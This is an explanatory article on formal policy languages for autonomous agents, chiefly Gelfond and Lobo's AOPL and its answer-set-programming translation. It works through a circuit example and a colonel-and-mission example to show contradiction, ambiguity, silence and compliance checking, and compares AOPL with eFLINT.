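# Policy languages for autonomous agents: checking permissions and obligations for contradiction, ambiguity and silence

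## Agents, rules and the logic used to check them

A policy language is a formal notation for rules about what an agent may and must do. The agent might be a self-driving car, a program that manages a computer network, or an AI assistant that carries out a plan for someone. Its policy is a finite set of rules, each of which permits an action, forbids it, requires it or lifts a requirement, usually under some condition. People mostly write such rules in ordinary prose, where two rules can conflict or a case can arise that nobody thought of. Once the rules are in a formal language, a computer can check for these faults before the agent starts work.

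A policy differs from both a goal and a description of what is physically possible. Balduccini and Gelfond (2003), in *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, describe an agent that operates an electrical circuit. The agent's knowledge consists of a description of what its actions do and when they are possible, a record of what has happened so far, and a set of goals. Given the goal of lighting a bulb, the agent works out that closing a switch will light it, and does so. Its knowledge doesn't include whether it *may* close the switch. Suppose a technician sometimes works on the circuit, and the operator adds a policy against closing the switch while the technician is there. The agent can still close the switch, and doing so would still achieve its goal, but it would violate the policy. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, built an architecture for agents that act on their own intentions but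 must follow the policies of their domain.

Whether a policy's rules conflict can depend on the physical description of the system. *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis* (Craven, Lobo and colleagues, 2008) describes a hospital where one rule lets a patient's primary carer read the patient's record and another denies access to nurses in training. As written, the rules conflict over a trainee who is also a primary carer. If the hospital's computer system never lets a trainee become a primary carer, the conflict never occurs, but this can't be determined from the two rules alone.

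### Where the languages came from

Policy languages grew out of computer security and network management. *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002) covers both fields and defines policies as "rules governing the choices in behaviour of a system". Security policies mostly concern access control, meaning who may use which resource. Management policies concern what a system should do when something happens.

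*A Policy Description Language* (Lobo, Bhatia and Naqvi, 1999) introduced PDL, a language for network management. Its event-condition-action rules specify what to do when an event occurs and a condition holds. The designers used it in a policy server that administered a software-based switch in a communication network. *A Logic Programming Approach to Conflict Resolution in Policy Management* (2000) provided a method for finding PDL rules that call for conflicting actions and resolving the conflict.

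Damianou, Dulay and colleagues (2001) explain in *The Ponder policy specification language* that Ponder's security rules map onto the access controls of firewalls, operating systems, databases and Java, while its obligation rules fire when an event occurs. The industry body OASIS developed XACML, an access-control standard, in the same years, and a July 2001 message on the XACML mailing list, *Pointers to Ponder & Morris Sloman & Co.'s work*, directed readers to the Ponder papers. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues first designed KAoS, a set of policy services, for software agents and later adapted it to grid computing and web services.

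In 2008 Jorge Lobo, who had already co-authored PDL and the hospital analysis, published AOPL with Michael Gelfond. AOPL is a language for permissions and obligations with a formal account of how actions change the agent's surroundings. Such an account is still needed. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026), a blog post, says that many authorization systems can decide whether a single request is allowed but not whether a course of action is still appropriate. The post argues that the system has to evaluate permissions repeatedly while the plan runs, because an AI agent changes its situation as it works.

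### States and actions

A *fluent* is a fact that actions can change. A simplified version of Balduccini and Gelfond's circuit, with the technician added, needs only three fluents: the switch is closed, the bulb is lit, and the technician is present. Each is true or false, which gives eight combinations. If nothing is broken, the bulb is lit exactly when the switch is closed, so the wiring allows only four of them. These four are the *states*. In a state, every fluent is either true or false, never both, and the combination obeys the laws of the domain.

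| State | Switch | Bulb | Technician | Can the agent close the switch? | Does the operator's rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | dark | absent | yes, leading to state 3 | no |
| 2 | open | dark | present | yes, leading to state 4 | yes |
| 3 | closed | lit | absent | no | no |
| 4 | closed | lit | present | no | yes |

The last two columns differ because a policy, unlike a physical law, does not determine what is possible. In state 2 the agent is able to do something the rule forbids, and in state 4 the rule forbids something that is impossible anyway.

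A *transition diagram* shows the whole system, with a dot for each state and a labelled arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. In this example, closing the switch leads from state 1 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4. The technician's arrival leads from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and departures lead back. An arrow can also carry a *compound action*, a set of single actions performed at the same moment. If the agent closes the switch just as the technician walks in, the system moves directly from state 1 to state 4. The agent has broken no rule, because the rule applies to the state in which the agent acts, and nobody was there in state 1. An operator who wants to protect the technician in this case might want a different rule.

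Diagrams get big quickly. Balduccini and Gelfond's own circuit has a relay, a second switch, protection against power surges and two parts that can fail. These give seven fluents and 128 combinations of values, and their laws allow 32 of those combinations as states.

### Four kinds of norm

The policy rules themselves come in four kinds, for which Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, uses the vocabulary of deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. Give the circuit agent a buzzer, and all four turn up:

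- permission: the agent may close the switch when the technician is absent, written permitted(close);
- prohibition: it may not close the switch when the technician is present, written ¬permitted(close);
- obligation: it must sound the buzzer when the technician is present and the switch is closed, written obl(buzz);
- dispensation: it need not sound the buzzer when the technician is absent, written ¬obl(buzz).

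A dispensation only releases the agent from a duty, so an agent that buzzes in an empty room has not violated it. Its main use is to make exceptions to a general duty. A dispensation, ¬obl(buzz), is easy to confuse with an obligation to refrain, obl(¬buzz), under which the agent must not buzz, because the formulas differ only in the position of the negation sign. Whether an obligation to refrain amounts to a prohibition depends on the language, and AOPL does not assume that it does.

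### Known false and not known true

Gelfond and Lobo translate a policy and a given state into *answer set programming* (ASP), a form of logic programming, to find out what the policy implies in that state. An ASP program is a set of rules of the form "head ← body", where the head holds if everything in the body holds. A rule with no body is a fact. The items in a rule are *literals*, which are simple statements or their negations.

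ASP has two negations, and policies need both. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added the second because traditional logic programming had no direct way to handle incomplete information. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, in *Answer Set Programming*, a primer that first appeared in 2009, explain the difference with John McCarthy's example of an agent told to cross the railway if no train is approaching. If the condition is written as "not train", it holds whenever the agent cannot derive that a train is coming, so the agent crosses even if it has never looked. If it is written as "¬train", it holds only if the agent can establish that there is no train. The first negation means *not known to be true* and the second means *known to be false*, so a statement can be true, false or unknown.

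An *answer set* is a set of literals that a careful reasoner could accept on the strength of the program. It must satisfy every rule and contain no contradiction, and, in Balduccini and Gelfond's phrasing of the principle, the reasoner believes nothing that the rules do not force. The word "not" makes this circular, since what one may conclude depends on what one has failed to conclude. The way out is to guess a set and test it:

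1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not L" for some literal L in the guessed set.
2. Strike out the remaining "not" expressions from the other rules.
3. Starting from the facts, apply the rules that are left until nothing new appears.

If the result is the guessed set again, and it contains no contradiction, the guess was an answer set.

### Three small programs

All three programs describe state 2, in which the switch is open and the technician is present. They leave out the bulb because it is irrelevant here. In the first program, both policy rules are *strict*, meaning they apply whenever their conditions hold.

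```
¬closed.
present.
permitted(close) ← ¬closed.
¬permitted(close) ← present.
```

The program contains no "not", so steps 1 and 2 change nothing. The two facts trigger both rules, which derive permitted(close) and ¬permitted(close). These contradict each other, so the program has no answer set.

The second program weakens the permission to a default, a rule that gives way if there is reason to think otherwise.

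```
¬closed.
present.
permitted(close) ← ¬closed, not ¬permitted(close).
¬permitted(close) ← present.
```

Any answer set must contain the two facts and ¬permitted(close), which the strict rule forces, so it cannot contain permitted(close). The only candidate is therefore {¬closed, present, ¬permitted(close)}. Step 1 deletes the permission rule because the candidate contains ¬permitted(close). The remaining rules produce exactly the candidate, so the program has one answer set, in which the agent may not close the switch. If the program contained "¬present" instead of "present", the prohibition would not apply and the default would permit the agent to close the switch. Learning a new fact can thus cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

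In the third program both rules are defaults.

```
¬closed.
present.
permitted(close) ← ¬closed, not ¬permitted(close).
¬permitted(close) ← present, not permitted(close).
```

If the guess is that closing the switch is permitted, step 1 deletes the prohibition, step 2 reduces the permission to "permitted(close) ← ¬closed", and step 3 returns the guess. If the guess is the opposite, the same steps delete the permission, keep the prohibition and again return the guess. A guess with neither literal fails because both rules survive and produce both conclusions, and a guess with both is contradictory. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets, one permitting the switch to be closed and one prohibiting it. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, give two opposed defaults with no preference between them as the typical cause of this result.

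A policy is *consistent* if its program has at least one answer set in every state, and *categorical* if it has exactly one in every state. The strict pair of rules is inconsistent because there is at least one state where it has no answer set, although it has one in state 1. The pair of defaults is consistent but not categorical. Neither property rules out silence. For example, a policy whose only rule is the prohibition has both properties, but in state 1, where the technician is absent, its only answer set contains nothing about whether the action is permitted.

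A program *entails* a literal if the literal is in every one of its answer sets. The second program entails ¬permitted(close). The third program and the silent policy entail neither verdict, so entailment alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous policy from a silent one, and a checker has to look inside the answer sets. A program with no answer sets entails every literal, because there is no answer set that lacks it. A checker therefore has to test for consistency first, or it would report that the first program entails both a permission to close the switch and a prohibition on closing it.

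Eiter and colleagues report that the first test, deciding whether a program has an answer set, is NP-complete even when the program contains no variables, so no known method is fast on every input. Solvers can still handle large programs in practice.

### What to do with a defective policy

There are four views of what should happen when the check finds a contradiction, an ambiguity or a gap. The first, Inclezan's, is to show the policy's writer which sentences clash and in what state, and leave the repair to the writer, since the engineer who encodes the rules may know less about the domain and guess wrong. The second is to design the language so that these problems cannot reach the agent. XACML and Cedar, a newer authorization language, have fixed decision rules that settle each request, whatever the writer overlooked. The third, from Tummala and Inclezan, is to let the agent weigh violations.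 Their agents attach penalties to broken rules and look for the plan with the lowest total penalty because, they argue, some urgent goals, such as a rescue, are out of reach for an agent that never breaks a rule. The fourth is to give up formal rules, leave the policy in ordinary language and have a language model interpret it case by case. These views can be combined, and sometimes they have to be. Tummala and Inclezan assume a categorical policy, so somebody must remove the ambiguities before their agent can weigh violations.

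## AOPL, a language for permissions and obligations

Gelfond and Lobo built AOPL, short for Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, by extending a smaller language of their own called APL (Tummala, 2023, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*). APL's rules could only permit or forbid, using the predicate *permitted*. The extension added a second predicate, *obl*, for duties. Another predicate, *prefer*, ranks one rule above another. The rest of the vocabulary comes from a separate description of the agent's surroundings.

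That description uses an *action language*, a notation for stating when an action is possible and what it changes. For a military domain it might contain the line "authorize_comm(C,M) causes authorized(C,M)", meaning that when commander C authorizes mission M, it becomes true that C has authorized M. C and M are variables, so the line applies to every commander and mission. The description also covers indirect effects and the assumption that facts stay the same unless something changes them. Together these laws determine the transition diagram, so the policy writer doesn't have to specify it.

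The military domain is Gelfond and Lobo's own example, which Inclezan retells. Its policy has three sentences:

1. An officer may not command a mission they authorized.
2. A colonel may command a mission they authorized.
3. A military observer may never authorize a mission.

Colonels are officers, so the first two sentences conflict when a colonel has authorized a mission. Most readers would treat the second as an exception to the first without noticing they had made a decision. In AOPL the writer has to make that decision explicitly.

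### The nine forms of statement

A policy in AOPL is a finite collection of statements, each in one of nine forms:

```
permitted(e)  if cond
¬permitted(e) if cond
obl(h)        if cond
¬obl(h)       if cond

d: normally permitted(e)  if cond
d: normally ¬permitted(e) if cond
d: normally obl(h)        if cond
d: normally ¬obl(h)       if cond

prefer(d_i, d_j)
```

The first four are strict rules and the next four are their defeasible versions, or defaults. Here e is an elementary action, and h is either an elementary action or the negation of one. The condition, cond, is a possibly empty set of literals that must all hold. These literals can involve fluents, fixed properties such as rank, and other permissions and obligations, but not preferences. Each default has a label, d. The last form, prefer(d_i, d_j), means that default d_i overrides default d_j. Only defaults can appear in a preference,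 because a strict rule always overrides a default that contradicts it.

AOPL can express a duty to refrain from an action e, written obl(¬e), but it has no form permitted(¬e) for permission to refrain. The nearest equivalent is the dispensation ¬obl(e).

Duties to refrain turn out to be useful for putting actions in order. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a mining robot that must collect gold first, then silver, then iron. Their policy needs two rules:

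```
obl(¬collect(silver)) if ¬has_ore(gold)
obl(¬collect(iron))   if ¬has_ore(silver)
```

AOPL has no word for "before", so the rules depend on what the robot is carrying now. Collecting the ores is the robot's goal, not something either rule requires. The policy only restricts how the robot collects them.

### How "normally" and "prefer" become exceptions

Gelfond and Lobo translate a policy P and a state σ into an answer set program, lp(P, σ), which contains the facts of the state and a translation of every statement in the policy. Each state has its own program, so Balduccini and Gelfond's circuit, which has 32 states, would need 32 programs.

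A strict rule barely changes. "permitted(e) if cond" becomes "permitted(e) ← cond". A default gains two extra conditions, shown here for a permission and a prohibition:

```
permitted(e)  ← cond, not ab(d), not ¬permitted(e).
¬permitted(e) ← cond, not ab(d), not permitted(e).
```

The last condition in each rule, also used in the circuit programs, blocks the default if the program derives the opposite conclusion. The other new condition uses ab, short for "abnormal". If the program derives ab(d), the rule labelled d no longer applies, but other rules with the same conclusion are unaffected. Defeasible obligations follow the same pattern, with obl in place of permitted.

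A preference supplies the exception. The statement prefer(d_i, d_j) becomes

```
ab(d_j) ← cond_i.
```

where cond_i is the condition of the preferred rule. Whenever that condition holds, the overridden rule is switched off.

The preprint of Inclezan's 2023 paper misprints the label in this rule as ab(d_i), which would switch off the preferred rule instead. A preferred rule would then disable itself whenever its own condition held, and could never apply, so anyone who copied the misprint into a program would get wrong verdicts from a correct policy. A second translation in the same preprint, which treats rules as objects a program can reason about, has the correct label: if rule R1 is preferred to rule R2 and the condition of R1 holds, then R2 is abnormal. *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, by Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, also prints the correct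 label, ab(d_j).

Inclezan and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a duty. An agent must normally stay out of a room that is on fire, but not if it is wearing protective equipment:

```
d1: normally obl(¬enter(a,r))  if fire(r)
d2: normally ¬obl(¬enter(a,r)) if fire(r), wearing_prot_equip(a)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

If there is a fire and the agent has no equipment, only d1 applies and the agent must stay out. If it puts the equipment on, the condition of d2 holds and the preference makes d1 abnormal. The program then derives ¬obl(¬enter(a,r)), which means the agent no longer has a duty to stay out. It still has no explicit permission to go in, because no rule derives permitted(enter(a,r)).

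In the translation, a preference takes effect whenever the preferred rule's condition holds, whether or not that rule produces anything. Inclezan's definition of the language requires only that the two labels in a preference differ, so a policy writer could mistakenly include both prefer(d1, d2) and prefer(d2, d1). In a state where both rules' conditions hold, each rule would disable the other. The program would then have one answer set, with no verdict, and would still pass a check for consistency and categoricity.

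### The colonel who authorized the mission

The military policy can now be written out. Its domain has two actions, assume_comm(C,M) for taking command of a mission and authorize_comm(C,M) for authorizing one. A word-for-word translation of the three sentences makes all of them strict:

```
¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M))    if authorized(C,M)
permitted(assume_comm(C,M))     if colonel(C)
¬permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) if observer(C)
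```

The second rule is broader than the sentence it formalizes. It lets a colonel command any mission, while the sentence is about missions that the colonel authorized. This makes no difference in the disputed case, but the rule also permits a colonel with no part in authorizing a mission to command it, which the original sentences don't address.

Suppose c is a colonel who authorized mission m. The relevant part of the program is:

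```
colonel(c).
authorized(c,m).
¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) ← authorized(c,m).
permitted(assume_comm(c,m))  ← colonel(c).
```

Both rules apply to this colonel, so the program derives a contradiction and has no answer set. Because one program covers the whole state, a contradiction over one mission also leaves the policy without a usable verdict on any other officer or mission in that state.

Gelfond and Lobo noticed that the first two sentences contradict each other and, in words that Inclezan quotes, "naturally assume them to be defeasible". The third sentence stays strict. As defaults, the first two become:

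```
d1(C,M): normally ¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)
d2(C,M): normally permitted(assume_comm(C,M))  if colonel(C)
```

For the same colonel and mission, the program is now:

```
colonel(c).
authorized(c,m).
¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) ← authorized(c,m), not ab(d1(c,m)),
                               not permitted(assume_comm(c,m)).
permitted(assume_comm(c,m))  ← colonel(c), not ab(d2(c,m)),
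                               not ¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)).
```

No rule derives ab for either label, so the conditions containing ab always hold, and the program behaves like the circuit's pair of opposed defaults. It has two answer sets, one permitting the colonel to command the mission and one forbidding it. If a colonel authorized three missions, there are three independent choices and therefore eight answer sets.

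The last step is to rank the two rules with prefer(d2(C,M), d1(C,M)), which adds one line to the program:

```
ab(d1(c,m)) ← colonel(c).
```

Every answer set must now contain ab(d1(c,m)), since c is a colonel. That deletes the prohibition whatever else the guess contains. A guess that includes ¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m)) fails because no remaining rule can derive it. A guess that includes neither verdict also fails, because the permission survives and produces one. The only answer set is

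{colonel(c), authorized(c,m), ab(d1(c,m)), permitted(assume_comm(c,m))}

and the colonel may take command. With the misprinted version of the preference rule, the extra line would derive ab(d2(c,m)) instead. The permission would be the rule that drops out, and the program would forbid the colonel to command the mission, which is the opposite of what the writer asked for.

Because the label d1(C,M) includes variables, a colonel's rank suspends the prohibition only for that colonel. If the label were just d1, the existence of one colonel would suspend the prohibition for every officer.

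The choice of encoding affects only the disputed case, as the results for a single officer and a single mission show:

| Officer | Strict rules | Defaults without a preference | Defaults with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel, authorized the mission | no answer set | two answer sets, one permitting and one forbidding | may command |
| Colonel, did not authorize it | may command | may command | may command |
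| Lower rank, authorized the mission | may not command | may not command | may not command |
| Lower rank, did not authorize it | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

Inclezan accepts the final encoding but objects that Gelfond and Lobo had to spot the conflict themselves. A person can do this with three sentences but would miss some conflicts in a large policy. A program that translated the English would produce the strict version, because nothing in the sentences marks them as having exceptions.

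### When a policy has exactly one answer set

A policy P is consistent if lp(P, σ) has at least one answer set for every state σ, and categorical if it has exactly one for every state. The strict military policy is therefore inconsistent, the version with unranked defaults is consistent but not categorical, and the ranked version is both. Checking these properties by brute force requires solving a program for each state. An argument by Inclezan improves on brute force in the common case where rule conditions mention only facts about the domain, not other permissions or obligations.

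In that case, the state alone determines which conditions hold, and therefore which strict rules apply and which defaults a preference has disabled. If strict rules produce opposite conclusions, there is no answer set. If a strict rule applies on only one side, it blocks every default on the other side, and the result is unique. There can be more than one answer set only when the conditions of two opposed defaults both hold and no strict rule or preference blocks either default.

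A writer can therefore test the rules themselves. Such a policy is categorical if its strict rules never clash and the writer has ranked every pair of opposed defaults whose conditions can hold at the same time. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an unranked pair does no harm if a strict rule always decides the matter. The test still depends on the description of the domain, which determines whether two conditions can hold together.

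The argument fails once rules refer to other permissions. Suppose the military policy used the two unranked defaults and also contained this rule:

```
permitted(appoint_deputy(C,M)) if permitted(assume_comm(C,M))
```

For the colonel who authorized the mission, one answer set would permit both taking command and appointing a deputy. The other would forbid taking command and contain nothing about appointing a deputy, even though no rule forbids it. Inclezan excludes rules of this kind from the analysis for now because they make it much harder to trace a problem to its cause.

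### Degrees of compliance

Consistency and categoricity are properties of a policy. Compliance is a property of an *event*, a pair ⟨σ, a⟩ made up of a state σ and the set a of elementary actions that the agent performs in it. Gelfond and Lobo define three grades of compliance with the authorizations in a policy:

- The event is *strongly compliant* if, for every e in a, lp(P, σ) entails permitted(e).
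- It is *weakly compliant* if, for every e in a, lp(P, σ) does not entail ¬permitted(e).
- It is *non-compliant* if, for every e in a, lp(P, σ) entails ¬permitted(e).

A cautious agent would require strong compliance and do only what the policy expressly permits. An agent that treats the policy's silence as permission needs only weak compliance.

Inclezan proves that every strongly compliant elementary action is also weakly compliant, because if every answer set contains the permission, none can contain the prohibition. The proof requires a consistent policy, since a program with no answer set would make an action both strongly compliant and non-compliant. Because of this overlap, the "weakly compliant" category does little to help an agent rank expressly permitted actions above unregulated ones. Inclezan therefore introduces a separate class of *underspecified* actions, for which neither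 permitted(e) nor ¬permitted(e) appears in any answer set.

Gelfond and Lobo's definitions of strongly compliant, weakly compliant and non-compliant events all contain the words "for every e in a", so an event can fall into none of the three classes, even if the policy is categorical. Suppose a colonel is also serving as an observer. At the same moment, the colonel takes command of one mission, which the policy permits, and authorizes another, which it forbids to observers. The compound action is not strongly compliant, because the policy does not permit the authorization, and it is not weakly compliant, because the policy forbids the authorization. It is not non-compliant either, because that would require the policy to forbid both parts.

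Meyer and Inclezan closed the hole in their APIA architecture by making a compound action non-compliant if the policy forbids *any* of its parts. An action is then strongly compliant if the policy permits every part, and weakly compliant in all remaining cases. Tummala and Inclezan kept the words "for every" but replaced the weakly compliant class with the underspecified one, which opens a second hole. The three schemes sort a compound action with two parts as follows, assuming a categorical policy:

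| The two parts | Gelfond and Lobo | Meyer and Inclezan | Tummala and Inclezan |
|---|---|---|---|
| permitted, permitted | strongly and weakly compliant | strongly compliant | strongly compliant |
| permitted, no verdict | weakly compliant | weakly compliant | no class |
| no verdict, no verdict | weakly compliant | weakly compliant | underspecified |
| permitted, forbidden | no class | non-compliant | no class |
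| no verdict, forbidden | no class | non-compliant | no class |
| forbidden, forbidden | non-compliant | non-compliant | non-compliant |

Meyer and Inclezan's version is safer for an agent deciding whether to act, because doing something permitted doesn't excuse a forbidden act done at the same time. Unclassified events matter less for Tummala and Inclezan, because their planner evaluates each elementary action separately.

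When a policy isn't categorical, it also matters how "does not entail" is read. Ordinarily, a program does not entail a literal if at least one answer set lacks it. On that reading, the colonel under the two unranked defaults complies weakly by taking command, even though one of the two answer sets forbids it. Tummala and Inclezan instead require the literal to be missing from every answer set. The colonel's action then belongs to no class, so an ambiguous case isn't mistaken for an unregulated one. The two readings agree when a program has exactly one answer set, which is one reason later work on AOPL agents assumes a categorical policy.

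Obligations are simpler. An event complies with a policy's obligations if its action a contains every e for which the program entails obl(e) and no e for which it entails obl(¬e). Otherwise it is non-compliant. As Tummala points out, there is no weak compliance with obligations. If the program entails no obligations, the agent has none, and the test does not consider dispensations. To comply strongly with a whole policy, an event must comply strongly with its authorizations and also comply with its obligations. Gelfond and Lobo did not say what should happen if a policy requires and forbids the same action in the same state.

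The definition also allows no delay in performing a duty. If the program entails obl(e) in state σ, the agent must perform e in σ. To allow an hour's delay, a policy writer has to add fluents that track the time. If two duties arise in the same state, an agent that can do only one thing at a time, like the mining robot, can't fulfill both.

### Checking what an agent did

The 2008 paper came with ASP-based algorithms for checking compliance. The idea is to turn each question about compliance into a question about whether a program has an answer set. To find out whether lp(P, σ) entails permitted(e), for instance, one can add a constraint, which is a rule with no head:

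```
← permitted(e).
```

A constraint rules out every answer set in which its body holds. If the original program has an answer set but adding the constraint leaves none, then every original answer set contains permitted(e), so the program entails it. The same test works for ¬permitted(e), obl(e) and obl(¬e). Repeating the test for each part of a compound action gives the grade of the event.

For a sequence of actions, the translation adds a time step to each policy literal, so that permitted(e, 3) means that e is permitted at step 3. A path through the transition diagram is strongly compliant with the authorizations if every event along it is, and likewise for weak compliance. Mixed paths raise the same problem as mixed actions. Inclezan and colleagues describe an agent that has to get from one room to another by one of four routes. One route is strongly compliant because every move is permitted.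 Two others are only weakly compliant because they include moves on which the policy is silent. The last route includes a forbidden move among others that are not forbidden, and the 2008 definitions have no label for it. They also don't distinguish between the two weakly compliant routes, though one takes two moves and the other takes four.

Meyer and Inclezan attribute these limits to the purpose of Gelfond and Lobo's algorithms, which were meant for an outside observer who judges afterward what all the agents did. A planning agent has to compare actions it hasn't yet taken. In APIA, Meyer and Inclezan therefore restricted policies to the agent's own actions and counted only future actions, treating everything in the past as compliant. Otherwise an agent that had once been forced to break a rule could never again find a compliant plan.

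### The case for the design

The policy language of Craven, Lobo and colleagues also covers permissions and obligations in a changing environment. Inclezan prefers AOPL mainly because it can express defaults and preferences, and because it works with domain descriptions that also translate into ASP, so the same solver can answer questions about both.

The advantage of defaults is easiest to see by trying to do without them. The military policy could have kept its strict rules and put the exception inside the condition:

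```
¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M), ¬colonel(C)
permitted(assume_comm(C,M))  if colonel(C)
```

These rules never contradict each other, and they give the same results as the ranked defaults. But if someone later wants an exception for emergencies, the first rule has to change again, and after a few such changes it no longer resembles the sentence "an officer may not command a mission they authorized". With defaults, the original rule stays the same and each exception becomes a separate rule, which the policy's author can read alongside the matching sentence. However, a reader can't tell from the original rule alone when it applies, and has to check the rest of the policy for preferences and strict rules that override it.

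The other advantage is that questions about the policy become questions about answer sets. Existing solvers can then check whether a policy is consistent or whether an action complies, so no one has to write a separate checker for each property. Glaze and Inclezan argue that these checks would be hard if a programmer wrote the norms directly into the agent's planning program as soft constraints, which a solver may break for a penalty. Tummala and Inclezan add that AOPL rules remain identifiable, so an agent can report which ones it broke, which would be difficult with soft constraints.

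These arguments come from people who build tools for AOPL, and they rest more on what the language can express than on measurements. Inclezan acknowledges that there was no existing comparison between AOPL and Craven and colleagues' language. The claim about defaults is easy to verify on small examples like the colonel's, but it is harder to judge whether the exceptions would stay readable in a policy with hundreds of rules.

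### eFLINT, a language for legal norms

Other researchers have made different choices for similar purposes. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller describe eFLINT, a language for checking software and its users against laws, regulations and contracts. Like AOPL specifications, eFLINT specifications describe states and the transitions between them, and use rules based on logic programming to derive facts. One of eFLINT's two main implementations runs on Clingo, a solver that researchers also use for AOPL.

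An AOPL policy needs a separate description of the domain, whereas eFLINT puts norms and effects in the same specification. One eFLINT example, based on a rule about weddings, declares an act of assisting with a marriage. The declaration specifies who performs the act and for whom, and that the act creates a valid marriage and ends the marriage attempt.

This example involves *power*, a concept that AOPL lacks. Lawyers distinguish the power to do something with legal effect from permission to do it. For instance, a person may have the power to sign a purchase agreement, which creates a duty to pay, without having permission to sign it. eFLINT was designed to represent physical ability, permission and power separately. In AOPL, the equivalent of a power has to go into the description of the domain. The military policy forbids observers to authorize missions, but if an observer does so anyway,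 the policy doesn't determine whether the mission is now authorized. That depends on whether the domain description, written in the action language, makes authorized(C,M) true for observers too.

In eFLINT, a duty has a holder, who must fulfil it, and a claimant, who benefits. It can also have its own violation conditions, which state when it counts as broken, as *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) explains. An AOPL duty has no holder or claimant attached to it, and it is broken as soon as the agent fails to act in the state where the duty arises.

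The languages also treat unregulated actions differently. According to *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025), an eFLINT action raises a violation if it does not "hold true" when someone triggers it. An action that no rule enables is therefore a violation in eFLINT, whereas AOPL would give no verdict. However, a violation doesn't block the action. For example, a system for handling requests to cancel municipal taxes shows users which actions would comply but lets them take others.

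Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider this freedom unavoidable in law. People interpret the same norm differently, two conflicting norms can apply to one case, and software can't force people to carry out many legal duties. They therefore want violations to be possible and visible, with penalties or compensation to follow. They don't expect a specification to be free of conflict before anyone uses it. Inclezan wants to show problems to the policy's author, whereas eFLINT is for software experts, and legal experts are meant to work in FLINT, a simpler language on top of it. Eleven software systems have used eFLINT so far, including an operational service that an industrial partner maintains. The AOPL agents from Inclezan's group have worked in simulated domains, such as the mining robot's nine-square grid.

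## Finding the rules that contradict, conflict or leave a case open

Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, settled the colonel's case themselves. Inclezan would leave that decision to the policy's author. To make it, the author needs a message with the conflicting sentences and the facts that make them conflict, in this case that c is a colonel and that c authorized mission m.

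The translation lp(P, σ) doesn't show which rules are responsible for a result. If two strict rules clash, the program has no answer set, and the solver reports only that. If there are answer sets, they contain verdicts but don't record which rules produced them. Inclezan therefore wrote a second translation, in which the program can derive conclusions about the rules themselves.

### Turning rules into objects

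The name for this technique is *reification*. Every rule gets a label, including the strict rules, which have none in the original AOPL. A handful of facts then describe the rule. For officer c and mission m, the first sentence of the military policy, read as a strict rule, becomes:

```
rule(r1).
type(r1, strict).
head(r1, ¬permitted(assume_comm(c,m))).
mbr(b(r1), authorized(c,m)).
text(r1, "An officer may not command a mission they authorized.").
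```

The head is the rule's conclusion, and b(r1) stands for its condition. Each mbr fact, short for "member", gives one literal in the condition, so a condition with three literals would have three mbr facts. The last line links the rule to the sentence the author wrote. Rule r2 encodes the colonel's permission in the same way, with colonel(c) as the only literal in its condition.

A fixed set of rules, the same for every policy, then works out which of the described rules apply. The central ones are:

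```
holds(R)      ← type(R, strict), holds(b(R)).
holds(R)      ← type(R, defeasible), holds(b(R)), opp(R,O),
                not holds(O), not holds(ab(R)).
holds(ab(R2)) ← prefer(R1,R2), holds(b(R1)).
holds(H)      ← rule(R), holds(R), head(R,H).
```

Here holds(X) means that X is in force in the state, where X can be a fact, a condition, a rule or a verdict. Strict rules, defaults and preferences work as they do in the original translation, and opp gives the opposite of a default's conclusion. The last rule turns any rule in force into a verdict. A further rule counts a condition's members and how many of them hold. If the two numbers match, the condition holds, so a rule with an empty condition always applies.

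In the original translation, permitted(e) and ¬permitted(e) contradict each other, so no answer set can contain both. The reified program puts each verdict inside the predicate holds, which makes holds(permitted(e)) and holds(¬permitted(e)) two different atoms that can appear together. Tummala and Inclezan later wrote the second atom as holds(neg(permitted(e))), which shows more clearly that the negation is now part of a name. A policy that contradicts itself about one mission therefore still has an answer set. It contains both verdicts on that mission, the rules behind them, and usable verdicts on all the other missions, which the original translation would have lost.

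### Diagnosing one action in one state

The checker examines one pair of an elementary action e and a state σ at a time. The amount of computation needed to check all the pairs is a separate problem. Inclezan adds three small programs to the reified policy, one for each kind of fault.

The core of the program for contradictions is a single rule:

```
inconsistency(E,R1,R2) ← holds(permitted(E)), holds(¬permitted(E)),
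                         holds(R1), head(R1, permitted(E)),
                         holds(R2), head(R2, ¬permitted(E)).
```

For the colonel who authorized the mission, the program derives inconsistency(assume_comm(c,m), r2, r1). Another rule looks up the two sentences, and two more collect the facts behind them, colonel(c) for the permission and authorized(c,m) for the prohibition. The program reports every conflicting pair, so three strict permissions that each conflict with two strict prohibitions would give the author six pairs to read.

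If there is no contradiction, the checker tests whether the action is underspecified, which Craven and colleagues call a coverage gap. It adds two constraints:

```
← holds(permitted(e)).
← holds(¬permitted(e)).
```

These constraints eliminate every answer set with a verdict on e. If any answer set remains, the action is underspecified. The published definition adds the constraints to lp(P, σ), which contains no "holds" atoms. As written, they would therefore eliminate nothing, and the test would report every action as underspecified wherever the policy is consistent. The constraints should be added to the reified program instead.

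A gap may be deliberate, but Inclezan gives a reason to report it, which is that an agent that looks for the most compliant plan may never choose an action that the policy's author forgot to permit.

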